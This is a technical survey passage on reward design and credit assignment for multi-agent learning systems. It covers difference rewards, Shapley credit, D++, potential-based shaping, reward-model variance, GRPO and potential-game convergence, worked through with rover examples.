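The Solver needs a different reward, because removing it leaves no answer. CCPO rewards it with a blend of the joint and solo scores, giving the joint score more weight when the Thinker has been helpful. With the published settings, if the Thinker's contribution has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the joint score has a weight of 0.52. Nearly half of the Solver's reward then depends on solo answers that don't count towards G, so the reward may not be factored.

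In the main experiments, CCPO did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. It did better on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the differences ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With another training algorithm, CCPO did better in seven comparisons, worse in five and the same in three. Li and colleagues report single training runs and note that CCPO used extra computation, so the small differences are weak evidence either way.

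### Shapley values

Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time can leave every agent with none. If two agents both find the answer, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, so both difference rewards are zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. The agents' values then add up to G.

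However, a fair division of G may not be a factored reward. With two rovers, rover 1's Shapley value is the average of its local reward and its difference reward. When rover 2 is at X, rover 1's Shapley value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5 if it also goes to X, and (3 + 3)/2 = 3 if it goes to Y. Rover 1 therefore gets a higher reward at X, even though moving to Y would raise G from 10 to 13. Both rovers end up at X, as they do under the local reward.

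The exact calculation also requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a Shapley-based method that instead removes each worker once, so in practice a worker's credit is a difference reward. SHARP masks the worker's part of the record and leaves the other agents' interactions unchanged. If those interactions include replies to the removed worker, the credit can be wrong, as it was when the designer deleted only rover 1's action from the day's record.

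In SHARP, an agent's reward is the sum of this credit, the team reward and a reward for valid tool calls. The planner, which assigns the work, also receives a bonus proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. This bonus can favour fragile plans. The planner earns it by giving one worker a job that no other worker can do, provided the job succeeds. If it instead has two workers find the same answer independently, it earns no bonus, because neither worker was essential.

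SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. Its reported gains are 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, but its gain over the best multi-agent alternative, which scored 30.81, is only about 6%. The tool reward may account for some of that gain.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also starts from the Shapley value. *CASI* (2026) computes Shapley-weighted credits for a set of searches from a saved snapshot and adds them to the score all the searches share.

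### Replaying the same luck

Language models choose each token partly at random, so two continuations of the same message can differ. When a designer replaces a message and compares the rerun with the original run, some of the difference comes from the new message and some from chance.

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove much of the luck by reusing random numbers. Their method, TWICE, adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. After changing one decision, it replays the later turns with the same random numbers. It labels these numbers by turn and line, so a longer message doesn't shift the numbers used in the rest of the run.

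If the two outcomes have correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). For an answer that is right half the time, the measured correlation of 0.57 reduces this variance from 0.5 to about 0.22. The average difference stays the same because each run, taken separately, is an ordinary sample from the model.

The experiments used a single agent that searched for information to answer questions. Surio and colleagues estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs for each. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a method that drew new random numbers. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.4% when the whole run received a single score and 42.7% with TWICE, which generated 1.7 times as many tokens. Doubling the number of ordinary runs raised accuracy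 only to 38.1%.

TWICE requires tools that return the same result on a replay. When the experimenters randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation fell to 0.36, but TWICE still beat the method that uses new random numbers by 1.7 points. In a team, the same technique could cancel randomness in later messages that the changed message doesn't affect, much as a difference reward cancels a distant rover's finds.

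### Learning a local reward for each component

All these methods rerun at least part of the system whenever they assign credit. In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) instead train a local reward function for each component, which scores the component's output using only its input and output. A component can be a language model, a search tool, or a rule that selects which model to use. The designer can then try many prompts or settings for one component without running the whole system each time.

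Wu and colleagues want these rewards to have a property they call local-global alignment. For any two outputs y and y′ of a component, it requires that

if r(y) ≥ r(y′), then E[G | y] ≥ E[G | y′]

where r is the local reward and the averages are over what the later components do. This is nearly the definition of factored, applied to average outcomes. Any output that raises the expected G must have a higher local reward. The one difference is that the local reward may also prefer one of two outputs with the same expected G, which a factored reward cannot do.

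To train the local reward, Optimas runs the system up to the component and samples two outputs. It then runs the later components several times on each output and labels the one with the higher average G as better. The training loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the better output leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The labels record only which output was better, so a pair with a tiny difference in G counts as much as one with a huge difference.

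The right local reward for a component depends on what the other components do. If rover 2 usually goes to Y, rover 1's local reward should favour X, but if rover 2 switches to X, the reward should favour Y. Optimas therefore updates the local rewards whenever it changes a component. For each update, it collects a small new batch of pairs and reuses some earlier ones to keep the training stable.

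The alignment is only partial. On held-out pairs, the local rewards preferred the better output 77.96% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for a medical question-answering system to 91% for a code-writing one. This percentage is similar to a degree of factoredness. When GPT-4o scored the outputs from 20 examples, its accuracy was 49.52%, no better than guessing. This result is a reason to be cautious about methods such as *MASkills* (2026), in which a language model judges how the team would have done without a particular skill instead of running the team without it, although newer models may be better judges.

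Optimas picks a component at random and improves it according to its local reward. Because the local rewards get roughly one comparison in five wrong, Optimas then runs the whole system on a small validation set and keeps the change only if the global score rises. This blocks many harmful updates, but a small set can let some through by chance. A change that alters some answers but has no effect on average can pass almost half the time.

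Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, for product recommendation, medical questions, document retrieval, multi-step questions and code. It improved all five. They report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for two of the systems their calculation leaves out an alternative with a higher score. Including it reduces the average to about 10.6%. In a separate test, better-aligned local rewards generally led to higher global scores.

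Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure converges to a component-wise maximum, where no change to a single component can raise G. They assume that each component has a unique best setting for any fixed settings of the others. Like an equilibrium under factored rewards, such a maximum can be far from the best overall. Suppose a search tool and a reader can each use format A or format B, and the system scores 60 if both use A, 80 if both use B and 20 if they differ. If both start with A, changing either one alone lowers the score to 20, so the validation check rejects any such change and the system stays at 60.

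## Making sure the reward tells the agent something

A reward can be factored and free of noise from other agents, yet an agent can still learn nothing from it because it is the same for every action the agent tries. Suppose a site is worth 12, but only if three rovers observe it together. Rovers 2 and 3 each independently go there on one trip in ten. Rover 1's difference reward is 12 if all three go and 0 otherwise. Even if rover 1 always goes, it receives a non-zero reward on only one trip in a hundred. If it goes on one trip in ten, like the others, this falls to one trip in a thousand.

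Too many rovers cause the same problem as too few. If four rovers attend, each receives a difference reward of 0, as did the two language models that both found the answer. So none has a reason to stay, and if two leave at once, the principal loses 12.

No factored reward can avoid this, because by definition a factored reward stays the same whenever G does. If G is 0 whether or not rover 1 goes, every factored reward is equal in the two cases, whatever its counterfactual term.

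A designer can relax the definition slightly without harming the principal. If two actions lead to the same G, a reward that favours one of them cannot lead the agent to lower G. But a bonus meant to break ties may also outweigh a difference in G.

### Crediting a rover for partners it doesn't have

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed rewarding an agent as if it had partners. Their reward adds n imaginary copies of the agent and divides the resulting gain by n:

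D++(n) = [G(with n extra copies of agent i) − G] / n

Setting n to −1 removes the agent and gives the difference reward. The designer first compares this reward with D++ for the largest useful number of copies, which is two if the site needs three rovers. If the difference reward is at least as large, the agent receives the difference reward. Otherwise, the designer adds copies one at a time and uses the first number that increases the reward.

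The table shows what rover 1 receives for going to the site.

| Other rovers at the site | Difference reward | Reward with D++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Rover 1 now has a reason to go even when no other rover is there. The method doesn't help in the last row, because extra copies add nothing to a group that is already large enough.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots and ten sites. Each site needed three observers in one version and six in another. They also tested mixed teams in which a site needed robots of several types. They report that D++ did better than both the team reward and the difference reward.

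D++ is not factored, however. Suppose each of the three rovers also has a small site of its own, worth 5, that it can observe alone. If all three observe their own sites, G is 15. If rover 1 switches to the shared site, G falls to 10, but rover 1's reward rises from 5 to 6. Rover 2 can then raise its reward from 5 to 12 by joining, and so can rover 3. All three end up at the shared site with G at 12, and no rover can raise G or its own reward by being the only one to leave.

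More generally, if the shared site is worth V, the first rover moves there when V/2 exceeds 5, which means V exceeds 10. The principal gains only if V exceeds 15, so D++ leads the group to a worse outcome when V is between 10 and 15. When V is above 15, D++ leads the group to a better outcome that difference rewards would probably miss, because G has to fall to 10 and then to 5 before it rises to V.

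The bonus also ignores how likely the partners are to arrive. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of an agent that finds a six-sided target and needs five partners to watch every side. D++ rewards the agent for staying there, though five partners are much less likely to come than the two it would need at a triangular target. Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor choose the imaginary partners. At the six-sided target, it can suggest partners that do nothing, which reduces the bonus to zero. The supervisor needs a good idea of which groups are worth forming.

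Adding imaginary copies of an agent doesn't help when a task needs a mixed team. If a site needs one rover of each of three types, extra copies of rover 1 never complete the group, so the reward is still zero. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer had each rover learn which types of imaginary partner tend to produce a reward. This did over 40% better in simulations than choosing the types at random.

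### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives an agent information during a task and takes the bonus back by the end. The designer chooses a potential function, Φ, which estimates how promising each state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies its rewards for each step of delay.

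Over an episode of T steps, almost all of these bonuses cancel:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state always has a potential of 0, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀). No agent can change the starting state, so the bonuses add the same amount to an agent's total reward whatever any agent does. Each agent therefore ranks its policies as before, and the Nash equilibria stay the same. The sum of the bonuses is a valid D(b), so a total reward that was factored before shaping stays factored.

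Suppose a rover starts three steps from a site worth 10, γ is 1, and the potential is the number of steps of progress. The rover receives 1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back. If it reaches the site, it collects 3 in bonuses and 10 for the site, then loses 3 when the potential returns to 0, for a total of 10. If it stops one step short, it collects 2 and loses 2, for a total of 0. Without the final deduction, the rover would earn 2 for a trip that was worth nothing to the principal.

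A bonus that doesn't cancel can become a goal in itself. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) cite the example of a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its bonus instead of riding to its destination.

Although the total bonus is constant, potential-based shaping still helps because of when the bonuses arrive. Early in training, the agent has poor estimates of what will happen later, so the bonuses influence what it tries. For a single agent with a fixed potential, Devlin and colleagues cite a proof that shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its estimate of each state's value.

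A potential that rises near the site that needs three rovers would attract all three during the same early episodes, when they could discover that the site is worth 12. But a rover that goes alone still earns nothing in total, so it remains an equilibrium for all the rovers to stay away. Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the set of equilibria.

### Shaping a difference reward

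Devlin and colleagues combined the two methods in a reward they call DRiP:

g_i = G(s′) − G(s′ without agent i) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential tells the agent where to look and, by the argument above, doesn't change the equilibria that the difference reward already had.

In one test, much like the bar problem, 100 agents each chose one of five sections of a beach, and a section was best with seven agents. Agents using DRiP learned 23.8 times faster than agents using the difference reward alone. However, the potential assigned seven particular agents to each of four sections and the other 72 to the fifth, which is essentially the best arrangement. The speed-up therefore shows how much shaping can help when the designer already knows roughly what the agents should do.

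Other potentials were less helpful. One that attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final G with both the difference reward and the team reward. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the agents can settle at a worse equilibrium or still be learning when training ends.

A second test gives better evidence for shaping, because the potential contained much less information. Four agents started near the centre of a 100-by-100 grid, with four sites near the corners. A site contributed nothing for an agent more than ten squares away, so early moves usually earned a difference reward of zero. The potential was the agent's distance from the centre. Adding it made performance 196% higher than with the difference reward alone. Without shaping, the difference reward even did worse than the local reward.

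Devlin and colleagues also gave agents the team reward plus a bonus based on a potential that needs no knowledge of the task, G without agent i. This did better than the team reward alone in both problems. It is not obvious why, because the agent's own move cannot change this potential at that step, so the bonus does not help it choose between moves while the others are fixed. They suggest that the bonus encourages agents to be in states where the others are doing well. Combining this potential with DRiP usually gave worse results than difference rewards alone.

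They warn that difference rewards can change the equilibria of some problems. This is consistent with the single-step proof, because a reward that removes only the agent's own actions may not be factored over several steps.

### Measuring informativeness

In Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a reward is informative if an agent can identify the right action without looking far ahead. Let Q_h(s, a) be the total reward over the next h steps after action a, including the immediate reward, if the agent then follows a good policy π. The measure starts from the gap

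δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

between the right action and a wrong one. The designer adds up a score based on these gaps over all states, all wrong actions and a chosen set of horizons. In one version, the score penalises a gap only if it is smaller than the true long-run gap.

Consider again the rover three steps from a site worth 10, now with a γ of 0.9. Going forward leads to a discounted reward of 8.1, and going back leads to 6.56, so the true gap is 1.54. But the immediate reward for either move is 0, so an agent that looks only at immediate rewards sees no gap. Now let the designer use the best achievable discounted reward from each state as the potential:

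- The bonus for going forward is 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0.
- The bonus for going back is 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54.

The whole gap is now visible in the first step. Devidze and colleagues prove that this potential gives the highest possible score under the version just described. But the designer can only calculate the potential by knowing the best achievable reward from every state, which means having already solved the problem. The potential also assigns a separate reward to almost every state, which is hard for a person to read. Their method therefore looks for the most informative reward that uses only a limited number of states.

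They also require every policy that is optimal under the new reward to be optimal under the original one. This is weaker than requiring the reward to be factored, because it covers only the best policies, not the improvements an agent makes before reaching them.

How informative a reward is also depends on what the agent currently does. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a measure that takes this into account. For a single decision, and looking only at the immediate reward, it is

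I = Σ π(a)² [A(a) − Ā] [R(a) − R̄]

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent currently takes action a, A(a) is the action's true long-run merit, and R(a) is its designed reward. Ā and R̄ are the averages of A and R under the agent's current policy. The measure is high when better actions earn above-average rewards and the agent takes them often enough to observe those rewards.

If there are only two actions, and the agent takes one of them with probability p, this simplifies to

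I = 2p²(1 − p)² × (gap in A) × (gap in R)

The measure is highest when p is 1/2. When p is 0.1, it is 13% of that maximum. For the site that needs three rovers, the average gap in both G and the difference reward is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. If the other rovers each went half the time, with the same site and reward formula, the average gap would be 12 × 0.25 = 3 and the measure would be 625 times as high.

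Devidze and colleagues used the measure to redesign the reward repeatedly during training. They tested this approach on two small navigation tasks, a grid with four rooms and a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key. The agent learned faster with the redesigned rewards than with the original reward or the fixed reward from the 2021 method. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different bad habits. The designer knew an optimal policy in both tasks, so the method is better suited to a teacher who knows the answer than to a principal who needs agents to find it. Devidze and colleagues add that a changing reward could make learning unstable.

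### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Designers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy by comparing the signs of reward differences, just as the definition of factored does. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is therefore factored with respect to the true reward.

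Razin and colleagues show that such a model can still be a poor teacher if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model actually writes. They measure this with the reward variance. For two answers, y and y′, sampled from the language model for the same prompt, the variance is

Var[r] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

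Their main theorem gives a lower limit on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance raises this limit tenfold. When variance is low, the gradient that drives learning is small. The proof shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly during training, so the model doesn't soon leave the flat region.

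Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a reward model gives 0.50 and 0.51 to the two answers a language model usually writes, and −1 to gibberish that it almost never writes. The ranking is correct, but most of the scale separates the usual answers from gibberish, which the language model already avoids. The designer could stretch the gap between 0.50 and 0.51 with an increasing function. The reward would still be factored, but riskier answers might get a higher average reward, as happened with the rover whose reward was G squared.

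Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models, with a separate, high-quality reward model as the true reward. They also made a version of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. The table shows four of the rewards, with accuracy measured on the language model's own answers.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
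|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

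After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy. Averaging variance with a broader measure of accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them designed to have low variance, so their exact values mean little. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, which fits the finding that informativeness depends on the learner's policy.

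### When partial credit slows learning

A follow-up from the same research group shows that larger gaps between common answers can also be a disadvantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how quickly training shifts probability towards each answer. In the simplest case, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

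The score of a common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a partly correct one 39% of the time, and a fully correct one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205. The partly correct answer's score grows at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, and the fully correct answer's at 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008, so training mostly teaches the model to be partly correct.

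If the designer also gives partly correct answers a reward of 0, the average reward falls to 0.01. The fully correct answer's score grows at a rate of 0.0099, and the partly correct answer's score now falls. This reward isn't factored, because it is the same for partly correct and wrong answers, but it can raise the true reward sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. The proof assumes a simplified model, a single prompt and exact gradients. They also found in experiments that partial credit can hurt when the initial model is noticeably more likely to be partly right than fully right. A designer who rewards intermediate steps, as D++ does, should therefore check that agents go on to complete the task.

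### When every answer gets the same score

Many language models learn from rewards that are simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the credit

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps but cannot create them. If the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, the formula is undefined, and standard implementations set all the credits to 0.

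*SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the problem by the share of questions whose answers don't all receive the same reward. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of n answers contains both outcomes with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that eight answers include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.01. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that GRPO's gradient is also largest when half the answers succeed. This favours making more attempts at questions of medium difficulty.

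*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case with 190 maths problems that a small model had got right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. Training on them produced no useful credit, and the updates came mainly from a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose adding random noise with an average of zero to each reward, so that the rewards in a group are never all equal. They report that this roughly matched the performance of ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps. They justify the method partly by citing Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance.

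That justification is weak. Razin and colleagues' variance measures real differences between the scores of different answers, while this noise is unrelated to the answers. If all eight answers are wrong, the noise gives some higher scores than others, and dividing by the standard deviation makes these random differences as large as real ones. The resulting updates average out to zero. The method may still help by making the model explore or by smoothing its updates, but it provides no information about which wrong answer was closer to being right.

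### The informativeness principle in economics

Economists have a condition for when a measurement belongs in a worker's pay. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considered an employer who can see a worker's output, x, but not the worker's effort, e. The employer can also observe another signal, y. Holmström showed that a contract can benefit from using y whenever it provides information about effort that x does not already provide. The signal is useless if the joint probability of x and y has the form

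f(x, y | e) = h(x, y) × k(x | e)

because, once the employer knows x, y then says nothing more about e.

The signal can be useful even if the worker has no influence on it. Suppose two salespeople work in the same city. Each one's sales equal their effort plus shared luck, such as the weather, plus individual luck. The shared luck has a variance of 9 and each person's individual luck has a variance of 1. The first salesperson's sales then have a variance of 10 for a given level of effort. If the employer subtracts 0.9 times the colleague's sales, the variance falls to

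10 − 2 × 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 1.9

The effect of the first salesperson's own effort stays the same. The best weight here is 0.9 rather than 1, because subtracting the colleague's sales also adds the colleague's individual luck. A difference reward removes shared noise in a similar way.

### Congruity and precision

A measure can be informative about a worker's effort and still reward the wrong kind of effort. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie's *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994) distinguishes a measure's congruity (how well it reflects the relative importance of different tasks to the principal) from its precision (how little noise it contains).

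Suppose the principal's benefit is b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are a worker's efforts on two tasks, and the measure is m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ plus noise. The measure is perfectly congruent if m₁ and m₂ are in the same proportion as b₁ and b₂. In this linear case, ignoring the noise, a perfectly congruent measure that rises with the benefit is also factored. If the proportions differ, the worker can always shift effort in a way that raises the measure and lowers the benefit.

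A technician on the rover project can look for new sites or check data from old ones. Each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal. The principal can base a bonus on the project's total scientific value, which reflects both tasks equally but has a noise variance of 6. It can instead pay for the number of new sites, which reflects only the search but has a noise variance of 0.25.

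In the standard model, effort costs the technician ½(a₁² + a₂²), and an uncertain bonus costs ½rv²σ². Here v is the bonus rate, σ² is the noise variance, and r is the technician's aversion to risk. The technician chooses efforts of vm₁ and vm₂. The bonus rate that gives the largest total surplus is

v = (b₁m₁ + b₂m₂) / (m₁² + m₂² + rσ²)

The table gives the results when r is 1.

| | Pay for total value | Pay for new sites |
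|---|---|---|
| Best bonus rate | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Effort on finding sites | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Effort on checking data | 0.25 | 0 |
| Benefit to the principal, before pay | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cost of effort | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Cost of risk | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Surplus | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The principal does better by paying for new sites, even though the technician then checks no data. Total value is so noisy that the principal can attach only a small bonus to it before the risk becomes too expensive. If the technician didn't mind risk, paying for total value would give a surplus of 1, compared with 0.5 for new sites. The two ways of paying are equally good when r is 0.4.

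Trained agents differ from the technician in both respects. They don't need extra pay to accept a noisy reward, but noise makes their training take longer. With a noise variance of 6 rather than 0.25, an agent needs about 24 times as many trials to measure a difference of the same size equally well. The designer can often run these extra trials just once, in simulation.

Effort also doesn't deter an agent unless the reward penalises it. The technician who is paid for new sites stops at 0.8 units because the bonus for doing more isn't worth the extra work. An agent with the same reward and ten hours to divide between the two tasks would spend all ten looking for sites. If the benefit were √a₁ + √a₂, with a₁ and a₂ now in hours, the principal would get 3.16, compared with 4.47 from an equal split. Further training would not correct this, because the agent is already maximising its reward. A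 precise but skewed reward is therefore a better choice when trials are scarce than when the agent can train for as long as it needs.

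## Checking what happens when several agents change at once

A factored reward guarantees that an agent cannot raise its own reward by lowering the principal's objective, provided the other agents don't change. But agents that train together usually change at the same time. Two changes that would each help the principal on their own can do harm when combined, and a group of agents may raise their own rewards through a joint change that lowers the objective.

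### When everyone learns at the same time

Suppose two rovers share a radio channel. If only one transmits, the principal receives useful data and G is 1. If both transmit, they garble each other's signals and waste battery power, so G is −2. If neither transmits, G is 0. With silence as the default, a rover's difference reward for transmitting is 1 when the other is silent and −2 − 1 = −3 when the other transmits.

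Both rovers start silent, and each finds that transmitting would raise its reward from 0 to 1. If both switch in the same round, G falls to −2 and each rover's reward falls to −3. Each then finds that silence would be better, so both stop and the cycle repeats. G averages −1 over the cycle, whereas it would have stayed at 0 if neither rover had learned. The team reward would produce the same cycle because it ranks each rover's actions in the same order.

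Taking turns breaks the cycle. If rover 1 revises its choice first, G rises to 1, and rover 2 then stays silent. But someone has to coordinate the turns, and a hundred agents need a hundred turns for each to revise its choice once.

Random updates need no coordinator. If each rover reconsiders its choice with probability r in each round, the rovers settle as soon as exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 2r(1 − r) per round. When r is 1/2, settling takes two rounds on average, but there is a one in three chance that both rovers switch together first and lower G to −2. When r is 0.1, that chance falls to one in 19, but settling takes 5.6 rounds on average. The bar simulations by Wolpert and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because the agents chose their nights partly at random.

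The rovers can also change their behaviour in small steps. If rover 1 transmits with probability p and rover 2 with probability q, the average G is p + q − 4pq. Rover 1's average gain from transmitting is then 1 − 4q, and rover 2's is 1 − 4p. Suppose each rover changes its probability by a tenth of its gain each round, starting from p = 0 and q = 0.01. Both probabilities rise at first, then rover 2's keeps rising while rover 1's falls. After 17 rounds, rover 2 always transmits and rover 1 never does, and the average G has not fallen at any step. But if the rovers start with exactly equal probabilities, they settle at 1/4 each, with an average G of only 0.25.

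### Potential games

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 theory of potential games shows why taking turns works for every factored reward. A potential game has one function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. Agents that each make a single choice and receive difference rewards are playing a potential game, with G as the potential. Under other factored rewards, the change in G and the change in the agent's reward always have the same sign but may differ in size, which makes the game an ordinal potential game.

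If agents take turns and each switches actions only when doing so raises its reward, every switch raises G, so no joint action can occur twice. If there are finitely many joint actions, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that pays contributors according to how much each one adds, which produces an ordinal potential game. The paper shows that the sequence of improvements can be exponentially long. It also proves that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a broad class of searches for a local optimum.

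Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo note in *Dynamics in near potential games* that several simple learning rules also converge in potential games, including fictitious play, in which each agent responds to how often the others have taken each action so far. But these frequencies can converge without producing a good result. On the shared channel, two identical rovers using fictitious play would both transmit whenever the other's past frequency was below 1/4, so each would end up transmitting a quarter of the time. If they chose independently, this would be an equilibrium, and G would average 0.25. But they would always transmit in the same rounds, so G would average −0.5.

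Candogan and colleagues mainly study games that are only close to potential games, which is what a designer gets by approximating a difference reward. Suppose errors in the reward change the computed gain from switching actions by at most ε. If an agent switches only when its computed gain exceeds ε, the switch still raises G. The agents therefore stop where none could raise G by more than 2ε by switching alone.

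With larger errors, the order of moves matters. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* covers games in which some sequence of single-agent improvements always leads to an equilibrium, but other sequences may cycle. In these games, a suitable scheduler, a rule that forbids certain moves, guarantees that the agents reach an equilibrium.

### Small steps over long tasks

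Many agents learn by policy gradient on tasks that last many steps. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to them. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, its expected total reward from any starting state changes by exactly as much as a shared potential does.

They prove that all the agents in such a game can safely learn at once. Each agent's reward has the same slope as the potential with respect to that agent's own policy. The simultaneous updates therefore add up to a single uphill step on the potential, and a short enough step cannot overshoot. Their proof uses a step size of

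η = (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA)

where n is the number of agents, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, and γ is the discount factor. Twice as many agents need steps half as long. With two agents, two actions each and a γ of 0.9, the step size is about 0.00014.

The agents reach a point where none of them can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The number of updates this takes is at most proportional to 1/ε² if the agents know the exact gradients, and to 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from sampled episodes. Halving ε multiplies the limit by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second. These are worst-case limits, so training may be much faster.

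A reward that works at every step may still fail over a whole task. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states. Agent 1 earns 2 per step in one state, and agent 2 earns 2 per step in the other. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the system changes state if their picks differ. Neither agent can affect its immediate reward, so each step taken separately is trivially a potential game. But over many steps, each agent wants to keep the system in its own state, and either can counter any fixed choice the other makes, so no pair of deterministic policies is stable.

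A difference reward computed separately for each step can have a similar problem, because an agent's action may change what the designer subtracts at later steps. This cannot happen if the agents' actions don't affect the next state. The team reward avoids the problem even when actions do affect the next state, because the expected total of G is the potential.

### Getting stuck where only a joint change would help

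Agents that converge may still stop at a poor outcome. Suppose rover 1 can observe site X, worth 100, or site Y, worth 99. Rover 2 can observe X or a minor site Z, worth 1. With rover 1 at X and rover 2 at Z, G is 101. If rover 1 alone moves to Y, or rover 2 alone moves to X, G falls to 100. If both move, it rises to 199. Under any factored reward, either rover would lower its own reward by moving alone.

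Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, examine whether a difference reward helps agents find outcomes of this kind. They use a model from evolutionary game theory, in which two agents update the probability of each action by the rule

new probability = old probability × (action's average reward / overall average reward)

Their difference reward is G minus its average over the agent's own actions, plus the highest possible G as a constant to keep the rewards positive. They prove that if the action needed for the best outcome currently earns less than average, its probability after the next update is higher under the difference reward than under the team reward.

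The search tool and reader from the Optimas discussion show how much this matters. The system scores 60 if both use format A, 80 if both use format B and 20 if they differ. If each uses B 20% of the time, the average score is 32 when an agent uses B and 48 overall. Under the team reward, the probability of B falls to 0.2 × 32/48, or 13.3%. The difference reward adds 38 to both averages, so the probability falls to 0.2 × 70/86, or 16.3%.

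The agents move away from the best outcome in both cases, but more slowly under the difference reward. Adding any positive constant to the team reward would have a similar effect, and would also slow the rise of B once B became better than average. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect agents to keep trying a promising action for longer, which may give them time to discover it together by chance. It doesn't show that they will escape a poor equilibrium.

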